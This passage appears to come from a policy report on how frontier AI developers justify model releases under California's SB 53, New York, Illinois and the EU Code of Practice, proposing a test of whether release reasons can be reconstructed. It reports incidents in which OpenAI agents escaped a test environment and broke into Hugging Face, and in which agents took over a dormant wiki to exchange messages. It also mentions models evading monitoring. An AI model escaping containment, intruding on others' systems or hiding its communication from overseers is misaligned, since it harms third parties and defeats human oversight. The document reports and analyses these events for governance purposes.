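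It interprets a superseded draft of SB 53, so it is a poor guide to the law as enacted, including on whether developers must give reasons. It is also less authoritative than the university's name suggests, since a note at the top identifies it as the unedited output of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model.

#### When the clause went, and why

After the committee's July changes, legislators amended the bill again on 2 and 5 September, according to the history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). By the second committee hearing on 11 September, the four summaries had replaced the clause. Legislators probably made this change on 5 September, when the bill was amended on the Assembly floor. At the hearing, Wiener said that he had taken a series of amendments on the floor and that safety disclosures had been "streamlined and simplified", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee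 on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

The removal was one of many changes to the bill:

| Subject | After the committee's July amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Results, and why the information gathered led to them | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
| Thresholds | Whether the model had reached one, and what the developer did about it | No separate item in the report |
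| Outside evaluators | Their access and independence, and any constraints on their work or on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
| Release decision | The reasoning, the process and the limitations of the assessments | No item in the report; the framework describes the review |
| Internal use | Public assessments | Confidential summaries to a state agency |

Legislators explained these cuts in general terms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns", and listed simpler disclosure requirements as one example. Wiener mentioned talks with stakeholders and the governor's administration, and at the same hearing Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final amendments came out of those talks. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and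 two technology trade groups welcomed the change to summaries but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

None of them specifically mentioned the reasoning clause. Companies may have objected to it, perhaps because a frank account of a release decision would help a plaintiff or a competitor. Or the drafters may have dropped it incidentally when they cut the report down to summaries.

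#### What the history does to the implied duty

American courts often treat the deletion of a clause during drafting as a sign that the legislature didn't want what the clause required. That weakens the implied-duty argument. The July text explicitly required "the reasoning behind" the decision, so reading the same duty into "other steps taken" would restore a requirement that legislators removed.

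The July version of SB 53, which called the framework a "protocol", didn't require it to cover the decision to deploy. It told developers to "write, implement" and publish the protocol, without adding "comply with". The final text includes both the deployment requirement and the words "comply with". So legislators seem to have moved part of the subject from the report to the framework and made the framework more binding. They moved the process of reviewing the evidence, but neither the report requirements nor the framework requirements mention the developer's reasoning about a particular model. This fits the limited form of the duty better than the full one.

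The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), from September, could mislead a reader on this point. It reprints a letter in which the bill's supporters trace "22757.12(c)(3)" to the expert group's passage on safety cases. That was the number of the reasoning clause in the July text, but in the enacted law it is the provision that lets developers use a system card. The letter also has companies reporting incidents to the Attorney General, although the bill had by then given that role to the Office of Emergency Services, so the supporters evidently wrote it for the earlier version. The letter is good evidence of the clause's purpose, but it doesn't show that the enacted law kept the duty.

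### Redactions

A developer may redact a framework or transparency report when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of the redaction and its justification in the published version, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A developer that blacks out the name of a pathogen in a description of its tests would have to add something like "we removed the name of a biological agent to protect public safety", which tells readers that something is missing and roughly what it is. The trade groups objected even to this, arguing in their joint letter that developers shouldn't have to disclose trade secrets or other confidential information at all, and that requiring them to justify redactions was less effective.

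In practice, the redaction rule may not matter much for transparency reports, because a developer can leave information out of a short summary without redacting anything. If the developer in the invented example leaves out its 3-point allowance, it doesn't have to describe or justify the omission, and the five-year rule doesn't apply. The July text had the same redaction rule but required full results and reasons, so a company that wanted to withhold something would more often have had to redact it and say so.

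### Risks from internal use

A developer may use a model inside the company for months before selling access to it. Subdivision (a)(4) also covers this use, because the framework must describe how the developer reviews assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model extensively internally. But that decision leads only to the nonpublic summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, which are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing.

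The July version would have made these assessments public. The enacted text requires the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. The annual public report that the office must produce from 2027 covers safety incidents, not these summaries. The trade groups considered even confidential quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them.

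This matters for release decisions because some of the most relevant evidence may come from internal use. If a model tried to get around monitoring while writing code for the company that developed it, the company might assess that risk well before considering a release. It isn't entirely clear whether the assessment would also have to appear in the later transparency report. The report must summarise assessments of catastrophic risks "from the frontier model", and the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's own use, so on a literal reading the developer would have to publish a summary at release. A developer could answer that the Legislature created a separate, confidential channel for this kind of risk, and that publishing the same material would defeat the purpose of that channel.

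### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed a good deal from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the act "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also describes the final version as closely aligned, though not identical. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because it follows SB 53 so closely, it probably doesn't require developers to give their reasons for a release either.

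Unlike California, Illinois requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. No other US jurisdiction requires this, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes the audits as annual compliance audits for large frontier developers. California's legislators had planned a similar audit requirement from 2030 but dropped it when they removed the reasoning clause.

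An audit of this kind could establish whether a committee met and reviewed the results before a release, which an outsider can't tell from a company's own summary. But a compliance audit checks whether a company followed its procedure. If the procedure doesn't require written reasons, the company could pass without having any.

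## How to tell a reconstructable decision from a formulaic statement

A company can meet a legal duty to explain a release without making clear why it went ahead. Neither the Code nor SB 53 contains a test for whether an outsider can follow the explanation. A workable test is whether the published reasons are reconstructable, meaning that an outsider can derive the release decision from them and say what finding would have reversed it. A formulaic statement, by contrast, is a sentence about safety that would read the same whatever the model's evaluations had shown.

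### Six things an outsider needs

Six items make a release decision reconstructable. Each can be present, partial or absent in a company's published documents.

| Item | Present | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion fixed beforehand | The rule, with a sign that it predates the results | The rule, but not when the company adopted it |
| Result with its uncertainty | The score, the number of runs and a range | The score alone |
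| Step from result to criterion | How the results led to the finding | Which results mattered, but not how they led to the finding |
| Weight of the safety margin and safeguards | The size of the margin, and how far the finding depends on safeguards | A margin or safeguards, but not their effect on the finding |
| Who decided, and on what advice | The role that approved the release, the advisers and any serious disagreement | Only a committee or a process |
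| What would reopen the decision | A score or event that anyone could recognise | A kind of event, but not how serious it must be |

Much of this list comes from Measure 7.2 of the Code, which covers the justification, the margin, how the company decided and the conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. The rest comes from published standards for reporting AI tests. The most detailed is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist of 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, companies should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. They should also give confidence intervals, connect the results to an overall conclusion, and explain what evidence would have changed it. The checklist also covers how long staff had to consider the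 results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

Microsoft researchers Palia, Gully and Brooks proposed a similar record for AI products in *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026). Companies would write down the decision rule, who accepted the remaining uncertainty, and what would trigger a new review. Readers also need to know about the advisers. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

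The three grades also come from McCaslin and colleagues, who give 1 point, half a point or none for each criterion. To check whether different people would give similar scores, they had five people grade two recent reports with a near-final version of the checklist, then clarified its wording. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025.

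Adding up the six scores would be misleading because the items serve different purposes. If any of the first four is missing, the reader usually can't derive the decision, however good the rest are. Without the last two, the reader can still derive the decision but can't tell who was responsible for it or when to stop relying on it.

The developer in the earlier invented example, whose model scored 48% against a limit of 60%, could cover all six items in one paragraph:

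> Under the framework we published in March, two months before testing, a model that reaches 60% on the protocol-correction test needs stronger safeguards. This model scored 48% without safeguards, averaged over ten runs (95% confidence interval 45% to 51%). We added 3 points for elicitation, because outside testers beat our scores by at most 2 points on our last three models. We added another 6 points for improvements over the next six months. The total is 57%, so we judged the risk acceptable without relying on filters. Our chief risk officer approved the release on the safety team's advice. Two of the team's eight members wanted 8 points for elicitation. We will reopen the decision if anyone gets 54% from this model.

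A reader can redo this calculation with different inputs. With the 8 points that two team members wanted, the total is 62% and the model fails. It also fails if the developer starts from the top of the confidence interval, since 51 + 3 + 6 = 60. The developer doesn't mention this second weakness, but it has published enough for someone else to find it.

### Two tests for a formulaic statement

Two questions help to identify formulaic statements. Would the sentence still be true with another model's name in it? And would it still be true if the result had been the opposite? Suppose a company has released a model called Lyra and writes:

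"We tested Lyra extensively and are confident that its risks are acceptable."

This statement is formulaic because any company could write it about any model. A company could write it even after bad results, because "extensively" describes the effort and no score can disprove that the company is confident.

"Lyra went through 2,000 hours of adversarial testing in 14 languages."

This statement is specific to Lyra and would probably be false if it named another model. It tells readers something about the company's effort, but it is still formulaic as a reason for releasing Lyra, because it would be equally true if the testers had broken the safeguards every hour.

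"Lyra stayed below all our capability thresholds."

The sentence fits every model that passed, so the name hardly matters. It would be false if Lyra had crossed a threshold, so it does carry a little information. But it can leave out the finding that decided the release, as it would in the earlier example, where the release depended on the elicitation allowance. "The opposite result" therefore has to mean the opposite of that deciding finding, which in the example was the total after the margin.

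"Lyra scored 48%, or 57% with our safety margin, against a limit of 60%."

This would be false of almost any other model and false if Lyra had failed, so it isn't formulaic on either test.

Changing the name is the easier test to apply, because a reader can compare two system cards and look for repeated sentences. But repetition can be legitimate. "We run every test ten times" describes a method, and a company that wants comparable results should be able to repeat it for each model. A sentence offered as a reason for release is formulaic if it doesn't depend on what the tests found.

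### Experiments, correct answers and safety cases

A reader can reconstruct a decision without repeating the experiment behind it. They can take the 48% on trust and still check everything the developer did with it. Repeating the test is often impossible because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, even a very detailed report may involve private versions of the model or private tests. Conversely, anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it and get the same score as the company without learning why the company thought that score was low enough.

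A decision can be reconstructable even if the reasons for it are wrong. Suppose the developer combines allowances of 8 and 6 points as if they were independent errors and releases the model at 58%. If it publishes all of this, every item could be present, and a reader could spot the mistake and work out that the model should have failed at 62%. A company that published only "below our threshold, with an appropriate margin" could make the same mistake without anyone noticing. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can likewise satisfy their checklist even if its assessment is "highly flawed".

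A safety case is more demanding because the developer has to argue that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Under the procedure in *Safety Cases* (2024), the developer first describes the whole system, including the people and procedures around the model, and the exact release it wants, such as giving 1,000 beta users access through a chat window. It then breaks the claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe into narrower claims, for example that the model's weights will stay on the company's servers. Evaluators use the evidence for these claims to decide whether to approve the release.

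The developer's paragraph above would fail as a safety case because it covers one test for one kind of harm and doesn't argue that 60% is the right limit. It only lets a reader see how the developer got from its own rule to its decision. McCaslin and colleagues call safety cases an excellent example of linking evidence to a conclusion, but much more detailed than a model report needs to be. A company could also have an excellent safety case and publish none of it, leaving outsiders unable to reconstruct its decision.

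### Short reasons and long system cards

A single sentence can be enough to make a decision reconstructable. Suppose a company writes: "Without safeguards, the model scored 3% on our basic chemistry test, and the framework we published in March allows release if the score stays under 40% after we add 10 points." A reader can work out that the total is 13%, that the model passes, and that a score of 30% would have reversed the decision. The company hasn't given a confidence interval or explained the 10 points, but no plausible error in the score or the margin would close the 27-point gap. It also hasn't named who approved the release, which weakens accountability but doesn't prevent a reader from reconstructing the decision.

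How much a company needs to explain depends on how close the model is to the limit. A partial account of the uncertainty does little harm at 3%, but at 48% the elicitation allowance determines whether the model is released, so readers need the reasons for that allowance. McCaslin and colleagues also accept short explanations where a simple rule determined the conclusion. For example, if a company treats a threshold as reached once a model passes a set score on three of five tests, it only has to state that rule clearly, not discuss how much each test contributed.

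Readers can't reconstruct a decision from a 200-page system card if it gives dozens of results and a conclusion without explaining how the results support the conclusion. A single sentence with that explanation can be enough. The lack of such explanations was a common complaint before either law required anything. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results, which often seemed strong, indicated safety.

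One example was OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and giving such help would have crossed its threshold for high risk. *new website analyzing ai companies model evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that o3 did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put the model just below the threshold rather than above it, or what results would have changed its conclusion, and publishing more results wouldn't have filled that gap.

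### Reasons written after the decision

Suppose executives approve a release on Monday because a competitor is about to launch, and on Thursday the safety team writes a careful justification. Every sentence in the justification may be true, but an outsider who reads it can't tell that the decision came first, and could score most of the items as present.

If the company set the limit and the margin before testing, the outcome follows from the score, and it matters little when the decision was written up. Otherwise, the company could have chosen them to fit the score, so the first item requires a sign that the criterion predates the results.

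A company can provide that sign by registering its criteria in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells the British and American government testing institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five listed conditions are met. A company could keep its criteria confidential at first by publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document that changes if anybody alters the text. When the company later releases the document, readers can check that it matches the hash. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists hashes of non-public registrations among the ways to support transparency, and also asks for a timeline from running a test to releasing its results. A gap of only two hours between the last result and the launch would suggest that the company had little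 time to weigh the evidence.

None of this proves that the executives would have obeyed the rule if the model had failed. Outsiders can get evidence of that only when a model fails and the company holds it back. Reasons written afterwards can still be useful, because a company that has published a 3-point allowance and the grounds for it will have to explain itself if it uses a different one next time.

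### Reasons behind a redaction

A company may have complete reasons but redact parts of them before publication. Under the Code, the AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions unless national security law requires them, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The office might therefore be able to reconstruct a decision that the public can't. Only published reasons count towards the six items, so the score depends on what the company removed.

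A developer can usually remove the name of a pathogen without affecting the derivation, but not the limit or the margin. If the developer in the example had published the model's score of 48% but blacked out "60%", readers would have to take the developer's word that the model passed.

An independent expert who has seen the full text can reduce this problem. McCaslin and colleagues don't penalise a company for leaving out sensitive details if it shares them with an independent party that provides a statement about them for the report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would let auditors publish redacted reports while giving the full versions to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that evaluators should explain whether the redactions affect their conclusions, which is probably the most useful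 thing for a reader to know.

But readers have to take an expert's statement on trust because they can't follow the reasoning themselves. If an auditor confirms that the hidden limit was above 57%, the public can only partly reconstruct the step from result to criterion. It has good grounds to believe that the model passed, but it can't tell by how much or judge whether the limit was sensible.

### Choices that look like technical facts

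In a November 2026 article, Martino Lena argues that developers aren't required to disclose that choices such as when to stop testing were decisions. The article gives three examples of judgments that readers might mistake for technical or routine matters. One comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused tasks in capability tests. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes because it assumed the model could do the tasks but was unwilling to.

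The way a company counts refusals can determine whether a model exceeds a limit. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 45 and refuses 15. Its score is 55% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 47% if the company leaves them out (40 of 85). With a limit of 50%, only the first method puts the model over it. All three methods are honest, and the choice depends on whether the company would rather overestimate a dangerous ability or miss one. Martino Lena acknowledges that OpenAI chose the more cautious method and disclosed it to some extent, but objects that nothing in the card distinguishes this value judgment from a technical detail.

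Her second example, from the same card, is OpenAI's decision to release the model although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Better measurement could show how much harder monitoring had become, but not how much loss is tolerable. The third example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Martino Lena thinks all these decisions may be defensible, but that safety shouldn't depend on companies happening to choose well.

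The six items cover some of these choices without any special label. A reader who knows how OpenAI counted refusals can recalculate the score another way if the number of refusals is also public. Decisions about when to stop testing are harder to detect, because a company can report a final score without revealing that scores were still rising when the testers stopped. If they were, the elicitation allowance should probably be larger. The template by Palia and colleagues already has a field for "stop rules", where a company could record this.

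Martino Lena proposes that the next revision of the Code include a public, regulator-owned taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which developers can't avoid value judgments. It could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Providers would place each decision in the taxonomy and give the principles behind it. The AI Office could then compare companies and ask those that consistently differed from the others why they did. It wouldn't tell companies what to decide. The Office could build a first version of the taxonomy from documents that are already public.

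But more disclosure could just produce more boilerplate. A company asked why it stopped testing could answer, "We stopped when further testing was unlikely to change our assessment." It could write that about any model, whatever the tests had shown. Palia and colleagues worry that their own record could become "compliance theater" if companies get credit for filling it in rather than for defensible reasoning. Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits could turn into a checkbox exercise.

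The objection is serious for Martino Lena's proposal, because she wants regulators to specify where companies must justify themselves even if the regulators set no standard for what a justification should look like. Companies could then respond to every requirement without writing anything informative. Comparing companies' answers would help a little, since identical answers from five providers would be easy to spot.

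More specific questions would probably help more. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by replacing vague prompts with concrete ones. For example, they ask about the question-writers' experience in the field instead of how a company developed a test. The AI Office could similarly ask for the date of the last test run, the best score a week earlier and the job title of the person who decided to stop testing. A company might answer that testing ended after 20 days, that the best score had risen from 44% to 48% in the final week, and that the head of product made the decision. It would be hard to give the same answer about another model, and the 4-point rise would give a reader good reason to doubt a 3-point allowance for elicitation.

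## What can be known about the EU Model Reports

A Model Report should contain most of what an outsider needs to reconstruct a release decision. But the Code guarantees access only to the AI Office, and very little of any report seems to be public. Outsiders know about the reports mainly from the Code's filing rules, OpenAI's description of its own process, and indirect evidence from meetings, researchers and incidents.

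### What the AI Office gets and what the public gets

Measure 7.7 of the Code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, requires a signatory to give the AI Office access to its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory can use a secure channel or send a public link, so companies may publish the whole report. Even if a company takes the extra 15 business days for the full report, the Office should have the justification at about the time customers get the model.

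The duty to publish in Measure 10.2 is much weaker. A signatory must publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The Code doesn't specify who decides this, so the signatory presumably makes the first judgment. The summary may leave out anything that would weaken the signatory's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

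| Material | When the AI Office gets it | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Justification, safety margin, and conditions that would undo the justification | By release | Nothing |
| Test results | By release, or up to 15 business days later | A high-level description, if a summary is necessary |
| Safeguards | By release, or up to 15 business days later | A high-level description, if a summary is necessary |
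| Key decisions in the risk assessment | On request, beyond what the report contains | Nothing |

The developer in the earlier invented example would have to report its 3-point allowance for elicitation to the AI Office. If it had identified 54% as the score at which its argument fails, it would have to report that too. Its public summary could say only that the model scored below the threshold on a test of laboratory skills and that filters block most dangerous requests. That summary would probably satisfy Measure 10.2, but readers couldn't reconstruct the decision from it.

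The last row of the table comes from Measure 10.1, which requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. They don't have to keep these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves paperwork, but the Office could receive an account compiled months after the decision. Minutes and emails from the time would be better evidence of why the company went ahead.

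### What signatories have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May as an explanation of how its practices align with new legal requirements. In the framework, OpenAI states that it documents a justification for why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. This closely follows Measure 7.2. Readers can learn from the framework that OpenAI has a procedure for writing justifications, but it contains none for any particular model.

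The framework gives some idea of how OpenAI reaches its findings. OpenAI sets performance levels in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a new risk tier, but the framework doesn't list them. Staff then consider other evidence, such as expert testing, and make a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". So even the AI Office might not be able to derive the finding from the levels and scores alone, without knowing how staff weighed the evidence.

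OpenAI's only example of a safety margin is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This is cautious, but a reader can't use it to work out what score would have changed a decision.

The Code requires risk tiers for all four of its named risks. OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. It describes none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The unredacted framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain tiers for manipulation, but the public cannot check.

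The framework doesn't make clear whether Model Reports will be public. OpenAI writes that SB 53 refers to Model Reports as "Transparency Reports". If the two were the same document, the Model Report would have to be public, because California requires publication. But OpenAI also writes that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting. A system card could therefore be the Model Report, a summary of it, or a separate document that covers some of the same tests.

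OpenAI published a more general account of its practice, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The article mentions model reporting once, in a list of subjects on which OpenAI's frameworks help turn principles into "practical decisions". It covers system cards, outside testers and a programme that gives vetted users access to advanced cyber abilities. It doesn't explain why OpenAI found the risks of any model acceptable, and most of it would be the same whatever OpenAI's tests had shown. However, its purpose was to describe the company's general approach, not to defend a release.

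Anthropic and Mistral AI don't appear to have published a Model Report. It is less certain whether Google, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI have published one, or a summary under another title. Some parts of the reports may be public separately. For example, GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that each report must describe how the company intends the model to behave, and OpenAI already publishes such a description, called the Model Spec. The Code also lets external evaluators control the publication of their own findings.

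Outsiders can't work out how many Model Reports exist by counting model releases. A signatory may cover several models in one report, and models released before August 2025 may not have one yet because their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

So little has been published that nobody outside the AI Office and the companies can say whether the filed justifications are good. They might contain exact margins and frank accounts of disagreement, or only repeat the wording of Measure 7.2 with the model's name added. A vague system card is not enough to conclude that the filed report is also vague, or that it is better.

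### Indirect evidence from the Taskforce and GovAI

The European Commission says the signatories have a Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. Public summaries of its meetings show which parts of the Code the companies and the Office were still working out in 2026.

One such part was the forecast of when a company's models will reach a higher risk tier, which every safety framework must include. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes how participants at the Taskforce's third meeting considered combining companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry. OpenAI's public framework contains no such estimate. Participants also discussed how to define realistic scenarios for harmful manipulation. Early Model Reports may well be weak on manipulation therefore, but this is an inference from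 the agenda. CADE's summary does not mention any filed report.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt more directly with what counts as a justification. Participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider going further because competitors have released potentially unsafe systems. Suppose a company sets a limit of 60% on a test of a dangerous capability and its new model scores 65%, but a rival already sells a model that scores 66%. The company could argue that its release adds little risk because anyone who wants that capability can already buy it from the rival.

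That argument depends on facts about the rival's model. If the rival has better filters, the new release could make dangerous help much easier to get even though the scores are almost equal. The argument can also become circular if each company cites the other's release. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office emphasised that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Office seems to accept, then, that the clauses have some place in a framework. It isn't publicly known whether any signatory has relied on one in a Model Report. This would matter a great deal to a reader, because "the risk is low" and "the risk is high but others already pose it" are very different reasons for a release.

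Besides wide discretion and poor comparability, GovAI's October 2026 report on biological risk found that developers have mostly evaluated models as ordinary customers get them, and have paid less consistent attention to arrangements such as trusted access programmes. Vetted users in these programmes may get a version with fewer restrictions, so a risk assessment of the ordinary version could miss the more dangerous one. The Code already requires a Model Report to describe the different versions and how their risks and safeguards differ. GovAI also found limited visibility into how providers monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk, before and after release.

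These findings would be stronger evidence about Model Reports if GovAI's researchers had read some, but GovAI doesn't say in its summary whether they had. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that a consortium including GovAI had won a contract to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the AI Office. Some GovAI staff might therefore have seen confidential material, but the contract doesn't show that they did, or that GovAI's report drew on any.

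GovAI could have reached its main conclusions without access to the filed Model Reports. The published Code shows how much discretion it leaves, and public system cards show that companies use different methods and baselines. GovAI's report is therefore good evidence that the rules allow Model Reports to differ widely, but it doesn't establish how much the filed ones differ.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the duty to update

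In July 2026, an incident involving OpenAI's own agents seriously tested the duty to update a Model Report. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The models had escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

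The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI said the unreleased model was mainly responsible for the incident. That model probably had no Model Report to update, since the Code requires one only before a model goes on the market. But Sol was a commercial model, so OpenAI should have filed a justification for releasing it.

On a plain reading, the break-in triggers the duty to update Sol's report. Near misses count as well as serious incidents, so OpenAI couldn't avoid the duty just by arguing that the damage was limited. Releasing a more capable model within a month wouldn't remove the duty either, because the exception for doing so applies only to the routine six-monthly update.

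OpenAI could still argue that its reasons for releasing Sol hold despite the incident. The agents were working in an internal evaluation, alongside a stronger model, and customers may get Sol with safeguards that the evaluation lacked. The strength of this argument depends on what OpenAI wrote in the Model Report. If the report called the risk acceptable because Sol would stay inside a test environment, the break-in contradicted a central premise. The incident would weaken OpenAI's justification less if the report assumed that Sol might try to escape and relied on monitoring customers' use.

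OpenAI's published tiers help only a little. Its second tier for cyberattacks includes models that can automate entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets". If OpenAI had already placed Sol in that tier, a successful break-in would reveal little new about its abilities. But the agents attacked a real company in a way OpenAI had not anticipated, which is new evidence about Sol's behaviour and bears on loss of control. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that the episode was a warning about two of the Code's four named risks. OpenAI therefore probably had to reassess Sol, and to update its report too unless the original had clearly allowed for this kind of behaviour.

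No update to the report is publicly known. OpenAI's account of 31 July, published ten days after the company admitted its role, doesn't mention the incident. But OpenAI could have updated the report without telling anyone except the AI Office, which must get access within five business days of the update being confirmed. The public gets a summary only under the same "necessary" condition as before.

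OpenAI's framework leaves the company some discretion over when to update its Model Reports. Its examples of reasons to update include "a serious incident" but not near misses or incidents with similar models. Because these are only examples, the omission doesn't contradict the Code. OpenAI also promises to "determine whether to update" the reports on its most capable models every six months, whereas the Code requires an update unless an exception applies. One of OpenAI's exceptions is that the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's version omits that word and also covers changes in the model's tendencies and in the tools and access it has.

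An incident report doesn't replace an updated Model Report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the Act and says that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. An incident report covers what happened, what caused it and what the company did in response. An updated Model Report has to include a changelog and show again, based on a full new assessment, why the risk is acceptable. OpenAI could have described the break-in in detail in an incident report without explaining why it should still sell Sol.

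The Commission reveals little about such documents, as a separate incident shows. In spring 2026 OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, producing about 18,000 posts in two months. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but wouldn't say when. There seems to be no similar confirmation of an updated Model Report for Sol.

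### Whether confidential reasons are enough

This secrecy arguably doesn't defeat the duty's purpose. The Code's stated objectives include enabling the AI Office, but not the public, to assess compliance. A confidential report can name pathogens, describe weaknesses in filters and record staff objections that a company would cut from a public document. The European Commission has also said that for signatories it will focus enforcement on monitoring adherence to the Code, so a body with legal powers should be checking the justifications.

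This is a good argument if the Office can check the reports. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026. They may be able to read all the reports. If ten providers each filed four a year, that would be about one report per person per year, though the same people also test models and handle incidents. Checking a company's claims against the model itself is harder. The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Without access, the Office can tell whether an argument is coherent but has to trust the company for many of the facts.

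Even if the Office checks every report carefully, the public can't tell. Customers can't look up whether it has accepted the justification for a model, challenged it or not yet read it. Elected politicians may be in a similar position. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained about the Hugging Face break-in that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", so OpenAI's disclosure to the AI Office evidently did not reach him first. Martino Lena argues that if outsiders can't see a judgment, they can't contest it or hold anyone to account for it when something goes wrong.

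Secrecy also makes the update duty less effective, because outsiders often find the problems. Outside researchers discovered the German wiki takeover, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught. In the invented example, the developer's justification fails if anyone gets 54% from its model. A university team might get that score and see no problem, because it is below the published limit of 60%. Only the developer and the AI Office would know that the result disproved the case for the release, and only if one of them happened to see it. The developer could avoid this by publishing the 54% figure, which contains no information about how to make a weapon.

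## Transparency reports of 2026 compared

California's transparency reports must be public, unlike the EU's Model Reports, so anyone can apply the six-item test to them. A system card covers many dangers, from hacking to manipulation, and companies test for each differently, so it helps to compare one danger at a time. Chemical and biological weapons are a good choice because SB 53 names them in its definition of catastrophic risk, and because Anthropic has had to decide several times in 2026 whether a new model had crossed the same threshold for them.

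This comparison covers Anthropic's releases from April to November 2026. It doesn't score OpenAI, Google, xAI or Meta, so it can't show whether Anthropic explains its releases better or worse than they do. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents are.

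### Is the system card the SB 53 report?

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names and covers both versions in one system card. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has filters on biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos is the same model with some of those filters relaxed, for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, seems designed to double as the transparency report required by California's SB 53. Its introduction covers most of the seven facts that the law requires, including how to contact the company, what kind of output the model produces and where to find the list of prohibited uses. On languages, it states only that Claude is multilingual and that quality varies. It also refers to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company says is for meeting both SB 53 and the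 EU Code.

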